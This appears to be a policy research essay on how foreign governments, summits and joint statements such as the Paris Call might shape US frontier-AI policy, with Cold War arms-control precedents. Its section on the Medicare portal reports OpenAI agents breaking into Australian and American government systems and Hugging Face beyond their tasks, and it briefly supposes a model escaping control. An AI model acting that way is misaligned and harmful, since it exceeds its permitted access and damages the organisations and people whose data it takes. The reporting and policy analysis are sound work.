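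This is a considerable achievement in British politics, and later governments have at least threatened to legislate. But a list of British supporters isn't evidence of what anyone in Washington thinks. The timing doesn't suggest British influence either, because the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed licences for developers of advanced AI in September 2023. Politicians in both countries had read the same public warnings from scientists and company executives that year.

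ControlAI also lobbies in Washington, which makes any British influence harder to trace. Suppose its American staff brief a member of Congress, mention the 100 British parliamentarians, and win the member's support. Mentioning the parliamentarians may have made the group look more serious, but the briefing might have worked without it. To find out, ControlAI could mention its British supporters in half of its briefings, chosen at random, and compare the responses.

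The group has at least carried foreign news to American readers in a small way. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) included one of the group's posts. But Common Dreams is a progressive news site, and its readers were probably already worried about large technology companies.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

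In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

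Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while he was in New York. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He told it that OpenAI would support tighter rules in Australia and other countries, such as mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic's representative was also open to such a law.

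American legislators could quote these statements when they propose similar rules. But a company has good reasons to be agreeable in front of a parliament it has just offended. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies were also waiting for approval of large Australian data centres whose computing power they had agreed to buy. Supporting a reporting rule in general commits them to very little until the rule specifies what they must report and how soon.

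On 1 October, a week after Albanese's announcement, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill on AI agents that hack. It would make the developers and operators of these agents civilly and criminally liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The timing alone does not show that Australia influenced the bill.

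However, OpenAI's agents had several American victims too, which gave senators a strong reason to act even without the Australian case. OpenAI found the Australian breaches in a review it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American company. The outlet that published Graham's article had also reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. The Australian case may still have added to the pressure, since it was one of the first known cases in which an AI agent broke into a government's systems, and a head of government announced it at a meeting full of American journalists.

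The United States was also ahead of Australia on reporting. California's duty to report serious incidents had been in force since January, and a bill on reporting dangerous AI behaviour was already before Congress when Kwon testified. Australia accepted its review's recommendations only on 10 November. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, reports in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that one of the 18 recommendations was to consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, and that the government would also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. If either country learned from the other about reporting, Australia probably learned from California.

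Even in Australia, the breach was only part of the reason for new rules. The government was already preparing AI laws for 2027, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, said the incident had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The public was also wary of AI. In an August survey cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

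Australia's clearest effect so far has been on OpenAI. Kwon told the committee that the company now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and that an alarm goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It had taken 29 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it internally. OpenAI was under pressure in several countries, so the inquiry can't be credited with all of these changes, and much of the evidence is OpenAI's own account. But when a company changes how it monitors training, the change probably applies to every country at once, and Australia helped bring this about without passing a law or persuading Congress.

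### What the social media age limit can show

One of Australia's technology policies has already spread. In November 2024 the Australian parliament passed a law requiring social media companies to keep under-16s off their platforms. Denmark and Malaysia announced their own age limits in the month before the law took effect on 10 December 2025.

Politicians cited Australia as their model, which is good evidence of influence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September 2025 that she was watching how Australia carried out its policy before deciding what Europe should do. This fits Shipan and Volden's definition of learning almost exactly. Denmark and Malaysia couldn't have been learning from Australia's results, because there weren't any yet. Their politicians may instead have used Australia's example to show voters that the idea wasn't extreme, as Linos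 describes. All these governments were also responding to similar worries among parents, so some would probably have acted without Australia.

The idea had partly come from the United States. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began work on a state ban after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, a book by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and told him to do something about it. His proposal helped lead to the national ban. Florida had passed a law to keep children under 14 off social media in March 2024, eight months before Australia passed its own.

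Australia's law has since entered American debate. In December 2025, Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat who has considered running for president, called for the United States to follow it. This is discourse spillover, though Emanuel held no office at the time. A national American ban would face a constitutional problem that Australia's didn't, because US courts have blocked several states' restrictions on free-speech grounds.

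The comparison is also less encouraging for AI, because an Australian AI law might not change any training run in California even if twenty countries copied it. Countries that copy Australia's age limit don't need American cooperation, since each can apply it to its own children.

### What would show a real spillover?

The introduction of the Hawley–Murphy bill is only weak evidence that the Australian breach influenced it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it did. Because there were so many American victims, there was perhaps a 60% chance that the senators would have introduced the bill that autumn without any Australian influence. If the breach did influence them, the chance might be 90%. On these numbers, the bill's introduction raises the estimate from 20% to only 27%.

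Suppose that one of the sponsors mentions Australia in a speech about the bill. Politicians sometimes add foreign examples to a decision they have already made, so the mention doesn't prove that Australia influenced the bill. If they are four times as likely to mention an example when it influenced them as when it didn't, the estimate rises from 27% to 60%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a direct reference is much stronger evidence than a suggestive date.

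Stronger evidence would include an American bill that borrows an unusual definition or deadline found only in a foreign law, much as New York borrowed from California. A legislator who has opposed AI rules might also change position and cite a foreign case as the reason, or emails or witness lists might show that British or Australian officials supplied evidence before anyone drafted the bill. It would also help to know which foreign examples failed to influence American politicians. If campaigners publicise only the successes, this route will look much more reliable than it is.

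### Could foreign advocacy make things worse?

Leicht thinks foreign debate and law already influence American policy. He argues that American safety advocates often have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European and internationalist ideas, and that the label "European-style" hurts them in the current political climate. In his view, campaigners made this worse by announcing that they wanted foreign laws and treaties to constrain the United States. He expects Americans to take offence if they see the safety movement as a way to bypass their country's voters.

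At least one powerful legislator, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has made this kind of accusation. In November 2024, he asked the attorney general to look into whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. The centre published Siegmann and Anderljung's study of the Brussels effect. Cruz complained about European governments' influence on American AI policy, and being from an English-speaking country evidently didn't protect the centre from suspicion.

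This shows that foreign links give opponents an argument, but not that the argument changes anyone's position. Cruz already opposed strict AI regulation, and he might have found another objection if the centre had been in Boston. Donald Trump, too, was already dismissing concerns about AI as a "hoax" when he spoke at the United Nations, according to The Journal (2026). Leicht himself writes, without offering polling, that the most damaging perception, of a movement trying to bypass American voters, has not yet spread. Hawley's bill with Murphy also shows that a Republican can still propose strict rules for AI developers while foreign leaders are loudly asking for them.

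Some Americans may welcome foreign pressure. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy advocate who had recently visited California said that staff at several frontier developers were very concerned about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to act. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported the remark without naming the speaker, as the meeting's rules required. The account of the staff's views is second-hand and comes from someone with a cause to promote. Another speaker thought nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development.

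A survey experiment could test the backlash argument fairly easily. Researchers would describe the same reporting rule to five groups of Americans. One group would hear nothing about the rule's origin, and each of the others would hear that it came from Britain, Australia, the EU or the United Nations. If about half of people support the rule, the study would need roughly 1,600 respondents per group, or 8,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A study of Republicans alone would need 8,000 Republicans. Leicht would be right about voters if support were much lower for the EU and UN versions than for the one with no stated origin, and right about the Anglosphere as well if support were also lower for the British and Australian versions. Members of Congress could still react differently, since they also hear from donors and companies.

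Until someone does this, foreign governments can reduce the risk by choosing what they send to Washington. Evidence about what an American company's agent did to an ally's health system is much harder to dismiss than a demand that Congress adopt a British or Australian law, which is easy to present as interference. American politicians can also use the evidence in a proposal of their own. Australia has so far made this difficult by publishing the recommendations of its review into the Medicare breach but not the findings.

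## What have the summits and joint statements achieved?

Few countries can influence American policy alone, so governments have also tried to act together. Since 2023 they have held four large AI summits, and in the autumn of 2026 two groups of countries issued statements about frontier models. None of these summits or statements created a legal duty for any developer. The clearest results are the network of safety institutes and the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Those promises resemble duties that the EU and California later put into law.

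### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They could agree partly because the declaration committed them to little. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged at the summit that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise, according to the Canadian news site The Logic. A smaller group, without China, also agreed that governments should help test models before release. The main result of that agreement is UK AISI's tests.

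South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety science, which Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* reproduces. The network of institutes grew out of that annex. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed separate safety commitments.

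At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts gave much more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada shows at least 58 signatories to the summit's statement, including China and India. Neither the United States nor Britain signed, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*, but the other four Anglosphere countries, Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand, did. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security, which is almost the opposite of Vice President Vance's complaint about excessive regulation. On frontier safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits but only "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Statement on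 Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*.

India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so American support for the declaration didn't signal a change of policy.

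Summits also let ministers meet each other, a benefit that the declarations don't show. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) came out of a meeting on the margins of the summit in New Delhi. Canada and Norway later signed both of that autumn's statements, though they might well have done so without that meeting.

| Summit | Main agreement | Who stayed out | What followed |
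|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; governments should help test models | China, from the part on testing | Tests by the British and American institutes; a shared scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies will publish safety frameworks; institutes will cooperate | China's government | Frameworks from twelve companies; the network of institutes |
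| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | The United States and Britain | Little on frontier safety, since the statement added no new duties |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI; companies will share data on its use and test more languages | No major AI power | Depends on what the companies publish |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Still to come | | |

### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

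Each company that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would explain which risks the company considered intolerable, how it would measure them, and what it would do as a model approached the limit. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that limit. The companies set these limits themselves, which helps explain why nearly every large developer was willing to sign. Four more joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

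In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published an assessment of the frameworks. Twelve of the twenty companies had one by then, but none of the Chinese signatories did. SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%.

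These scores measure how far AI companies are from the practices of older industries, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its Seoul promise. The scores also rate companies' written frameworks, not how well companies follow them. But SaferAI found almost everywhere that companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Those two gaps matter to the Seoul promise because a commitment to stop at a limit means very little if nobody can tell where the limit is.

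The commitments probably led some companies to write frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs, but several others, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published their first ones in the weeks around the Paris deadline. Companies acting only for their own reasons would be unlikely to publish so close together. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 followed later that year. The existing frameworks must have made both easier to adopt, but as a result both also started from what the companies had found acceptable.

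### Two attempts to agree on the facts

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a shared account of what scientists know about AI's capabilities and risks. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, chairs it, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the roughly 100 independent experts who write the report decide what goes in. They don't recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can still support the work.

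An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions came out before the summits in Paris and New Delhi, so governments have used it mainly to brief their ministers. Decisions that depended on it are much harder to find. Neither of the statements from the autumn of 2026 mentions the report, although the second names five earlier initiatives that its signatories were building on. The report may still have influenced the officials who drafted those statements, and Bengio took part in the meeting that produced the second.

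In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss that summary. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The secretary-general proposes the experts and the Assembly appoints them. It approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

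Every UN member had a vote on the panel, so countries that were not invited to Bletchley may trust it more. But neither group of scientists can inspect an unreleased model or make a company answer questions. Both depend on what developers and testers choose to publish, so their reports will overlap a good deal.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short statement as world leaders gathered at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out its three requests:

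- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

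Verification here means ways for the parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it.

The first 22 signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Press reports also give 21 or 22 countries, in some cases perhaps because they counted leaders or the Commission as countries.

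The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and New Zealand had not signed the September Call by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France led a similar declaration in November that mentions the Call as groundwork, but this doesn't amount to endorsing it. It is unclear whether France has joined the Call since.

Support has grown in other ways. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting on 28 October (Calea Europeană, *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). Some of them may not have endorsed the Call, since attending did not amount to signing. Romania, which was not among the first signatories, sent its foreign minister. Experts from the interested countries will examine how to make AI safer and what international mechanisms might help, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Norway will also follow up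 the Call when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

The signatories did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, and the Greek news site Infocom, relaying Stubb's interview with POLITICO, reports that the organisers left this out deliberately. Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join, and a demand to slow down would have made that much less likely. He personally wanted a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open because some governments distrust the UN.

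The third request could still lead to a slowdown. If states met whenever a model crossed a threshold, they might agree to delay the next model. But the signatories haven't named any thresholds, and a duty to meet wouldn't require states to stop development. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the statement doesn't create an agency or a mandatory testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate all of this later.

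The signatories could partly carry out the first request themselves. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires testing but doesn't require that outsiders do it. The other twelve could pass a law requiring independent tests of any frontier model sold in their markets, though none seems to have done so. Bahrain or Iceland alone could hardly make OpenAI comply, but OpenAI would find it harder to ignore the same law in twelve countries, including Australia, Canada and Singapore.

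### The G7, the G20 and Donald Trump

When the G7 countries, a group of seven large democracies, met at Évian in France that June, they worried instead about whether they could get American AI at all. DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) describes access to advanced systems as a key topic. Macron urged the United States not to keep the best models to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if they cut off foreign customers' access, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. He wanted the democracies to start with cooperation between their security agencies, and to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments.

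An American-led coalition of this kind might give its members early warning of dangerous capabilities. It would do nothing to slow the race, and might speed it up, since one of its purposes would be to stay ahead of China. Members would also depend on the US government's goodwill, as Britain does for its early access to models.

Donald Trump responded to the wider campaign for international rules in September, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Hughes reported that his government would encourage AI and monitor it through the Department of Justice. Trump did not reject all cooperation, though. Seven weeks after the speech, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the French president's meeting on AI safety.

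Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree on a single set of global principles and standards covering transparency and access to models. He also hopes to get technology companies to sign up, which AP considers the harder task. The G20 has an advantage over the Norwegian and Finnish initiative because the United States and China are both members. Støre thinks the G7 and G20 could be more focused than the UN, according to Infocom, and has asked both to do more. When Britain and Norway signed their agreement in November, they also promised to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other (Cabinet Office).

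The G20 works by consensus, so Trump can block any statement he dislikes. Only five of its 19 member countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) were among the first to sign the September Call. Burnham could offer the whole group a text close to the New Delhi declaration, which the United States might accept because it would change very little. Or he could take a stronger text to a smaller group and accept that the United States will not join. He might avoid this choice with a narrow agreement on reporting incidents, since the Trump administration has already told American developers to report theirs.

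### What was new in the Paris Call

The second statement of the autumn was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Macron presented on 9 November after a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. Both governments and frontier developers signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

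It is unclear which countries signed. Canada's government named six (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those nine are the host and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so Dutch officials may have copied the list of participants. The three may instead have joined late, since the declaration was open to new signatories. The discrepancy matters most for Britain, which had stayed out of the September Call.

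Some of the developers' promises go further than the Seoul commitments. They promised to set up ways to shut down their models, including during training and when only their own staff use them. This would cover models that never reach the European market, which the AI Act may miss. Governments and companies will also publish the less sensitive results of their tests in a standard format, in one public repository. If they do, an outsider could compare OpenAI's model with Anthropic's without relying on how each company presents its results.

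In other respects the Paris Call is weaker. Companies promised in Seoul to set limits and not to build a model that exceeded them, while in Paris they promised to be able to switch a model off, without saying when they would. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company many grounds to refuse. They will only explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. Google, Meta and Amazon, which all signed in Seoul, were missing from the first lists of signatories in Paris.

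### Can a text that binds nobody be useful?

Critics of these statements have a lot of evidence. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to its contents but thinks it will never work without regulators to follow it up. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, he cites the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police.

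That case shows what can go wrong when a company decides whom to warn. The statements could make this worse if governments sign them instead of passing laws. Canada's government gave up nothing by signing the Paris Call, and a minister can now cite it whenever someone asks why Canada has no law on frontier AI. No one can know whether Canada would otherwise have passed one, but any government that signs such a text should have to explain what it will do at home.

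The best argument for the statements is that governments may need them later. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have very little time, and would probably use whatever drafts, definitions and institutions already existed. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described the September Call as just a call to action, but said it might show that middle powers are building the tools they need to coordinate.

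As a made-up example, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI disaster in the next five years makes binding limits possible. Governments starting from nothing might then have a 10% chance of reaching a useful agreement, while governments with a draft and a working group of experts might have a 30% chance. The preparation would add four percentage points to the overall chance of an agreement. That's a small gain, but a few dozen officials could do the work, and there are probably few cheaper ways to achieve it.

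The summer of 2026 was a mild test of whether governments reuse what earlier summits left behind. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and within about ten weeks 20 countries had agreed on a statement that alludes to such incidents. The statement relied heavily on older ideas, such as testing before release, which a smaller group had discussed at Bletchley. In November the signatories of the Paris Call turned to the existing network of institutes to make test results comparable. So governments do seem to reuse earlier work. But neither the United States nor China signed either text, despite the incidents. A worse disaster might persuade them to sign, or it might make each of them more determined to control the technology alone.

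The texts' usefulness in a crisis also depends on their content, and the most important parts are still missing. If a model escaped its developer's control next spring, governments would have a sentence in the September Call about meeting when models cross capability thresholds. They would still have to decide what the thresholds were, who would call the meeting, and what evidence a company would have to bring. The experts who have been working on the Call since October could draft answers to all three questions without American or Chinese permission.

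They would also do well to set a deadline. The Seoul commitments had one, and several companies published their first frameworks just as it arrived. Neither the September Call nor the Paris Call has a deadline. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be a natural one for both the experts' draft and the companies' first standardised test results.

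## What did smaller states achieve in nuclear and weapons agreements?

Countries without nuclear weapons were in a similar position during the Cold War. A nuclear war would have harmed them too, but they had no weapons to give up in exchange for anyone else's restraint. Some tried to influence the nuclear powers anyway, and others later campaigned against landmines. They did best when they helped the great powers do something those powers already partly wanted.

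### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons and other members from acquiring them. The Irish Times' *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time* (2025) calls it arguably Ireland's most important diplomatic achievement.

In 1957 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, suggested that foreign forces withdraw from central Europe, which annoyed the United States and produced no agreement. In 1958 he proposed a narrower bargain at the UN, under which nuclear powers would not supply the weapons to other countries and those countries would not make them. The State Department called this "potentially dangerous", according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. NATO was discussing ways to share American nuclear weapons, and its members feared that Aiken's idea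 would interfere. He withdrew his draft and settled for a vote on one paragraph about the danger of more nuclear states. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, as the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*.

Even so, the American ambassador to the UN warned that the idea had "great appeal" and would be hard to oppose in public (O'Driscoll (2025), in *‘A real bell ringer in international politics’*). A telegram in the National Security Archive, apparently from October 1959, suggests that the United States accepted that year's Irish text partly to prevent a worse one. A year later the State Department again worried that the resolution would restrict NATO. The United States became willing to overrule its allies' doubts only under President Kennedy, from 1961.

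*Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report to Dublin, describes how the Irish prepared the 1961 resolution. They showed a draft to seven governments, including both superpowers, and moved the mention of inspection from the main request to the preamble to suit Moscow. They also left out any mention of American weapons stationed in allied countries. A separate Swedish draft raised that subject, and the United States, Britain and France voted against it in committee. France still planned to abstain on the Irish text, so the Irish persuaded the French delegation to let it pass without a vote.

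Countries would probably have agreed on some kind of treaty without Ireland. Both superpowers had mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons in their disarmament proposals that year, the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would get the bomb, and China's first test in 1964 gave everyone another reason to act. India's delegate claimed that his country had raised the problem in 1956. The two superpowers then led the negotiations, and Ireland left the details to them. Ireland's contribution was to put the subject on the agenda early and to supply a basic bargain that every UN member had accepted.

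The treaty has not completely stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and now have them, and North Korea left in 2003 before testing its own. But Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today.

### Sweden and the detection of nuclear tests

Governments that want to ban nuclear tests need to know whether anyone is cheating. Tests in the atmosphere are easy to detect from their radioactive debris. A deep underground test may release none, but seismologists can still detect its shock wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, so the two usually look different on a seismograph. Small explosions are harder to distinguish from the many small earthquakes.

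In 1958, experts in Geneva considered a British proposal for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the scientists who later worked on such monitoring, reports that the posts would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviet Union expected about 20 such visits a year and the United States about 100. Soviet leaders saw inspections as an opportunity for spying, so better seismology could ease a political dispute by reducing the number of inspections needed.

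After a meeting in 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional conferences would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. Swedes chaired it for its whole existence, and a Norwegian was its scientific secretary. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries.

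At first, analysts at each station measured the seismic signals by hand and sent the numbers by telex over the world's weather network. The group then ran three global trials, in 1984, 1991 and from 1995 to 2000, mostly using natural earthquakes. The second trial added full recordings of the signals, sent over faster links, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. More than 50 countries took part in the third, which became the basis for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

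That treaty is still not in force, because all 44 countries on a fixed list must ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. Its monitoring system already works, though. It has about 300 stations, six of them in Norway (NORSAR, 2025), and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Dahlman, in *The CTBT*, credits the treaty with creating a norm against testing among its signatories.

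The superpowers had excellent seismologists and would have monitored each other without Sweden, but a country accused of cheating can easily dismiss its rival's data. The Swedish-led group gave everyone shared measurements and did most of the slow technical work before serious negotiations began in 1994. Without the group, the negotiators would probably have had to design the monitoring system first or sign a treaty with weaker checks.

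### An offer that Washington refused

Sweden also took part in the Six-Nation Initiative, with Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico and Tanzania. In October 1985 their leaders asked Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to stop nuclear testing for twelve months, and offered to help monitor the halt from their territories (United Nations' *Letter dated 30 October 1985*). The Soviet Union had already stopped that August. Gorbachev urged Reagan to accept the offer, but the White House answered that it would continue testing "to ensure the reliability and safety of the U.S. arsenal" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*).

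In March 1986, Reagan instead proposed better ways to measure the size of nuclear explosions, so that each side could check whether the other was keeping to an existing limit of 150 kilotons (Reagan Library, 1986). This addressed a dispute about past Soviet tests, but it did not require either country to stop testing.

The six then made their offer much more specific. The United Nations' *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986* describes a plan for five to eight temporary seismic stations around each of the three main American and Soviet test sites. The six would also post observers at 20 to 30 existing stations in each country to check that the instruments worked and that nobody left out data. Both arrangements would last for an initial year while experts designed permanent ones.

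Later that month the State Department again rejected a halt to testing, saying it was against American security interests. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reports that US officials also mentioned the difficulty of checking compliance and the tests they needed for missile defence. The six had offered to solve the problem of checking compliance, but a halt would still have ended tests that the United States wanted. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

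The offer may have added a little to the pressure for a ban, but it didn't stop any American tests. Private scientists achieved something similar on a smaller scale in July 1986, when a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their work also showed that monitoring was possible, but the United States kept testing until 1992.

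### Canada and the landmine ban

Canada pursued a ban on anti-personnel mines without the great powers. These mines kill and injure civilians long after a war ends, and by 1996 a large campaign was calling for a ban. But governments were negotiating by consensus, so any of them could block it, and that May they agreed only on weaker restrictions. In October Canada hosted about 50 sympathetic governments in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone back to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997.

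Austria wrote the first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty, and countries negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of up to nine years, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

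Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Many countries that had used mines or suffered from them joined, so the treaty could save lives without the great powers. Some members would have given up mines without the treaty, as Belgium did in 1995, and campaigners had built most of the public support before Canada made its offer. But by setting a deadline and refusing to wait for consensus, Canada probably made the treaty stricter and brought it about years sooner.

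The effect on countries outside the treaty is harder to see. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the ban. Barack Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored the limits in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which is outside the treaty, has used mines on a huge scale in its invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty because of the Russian threat. A ban may not last if its members feel threatened by a neighbour that hasn't joined.

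### New Zealand's refusal

New Zealand's government, elected in July 1984, decided to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of its ports. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship had nuclear weapons. In early 1985, New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan, because it couldn't be sure that the ship had no nuclear weapons.

The United States cut back military exercises and intelligence sharing, and in August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. It did not impose general trade sanctions, though many New Zealanders had worried it would. New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987. The policy remained popular, and the loss of protection was bearable for a country with no hostile neighbours. No American warship visited again until 2016.

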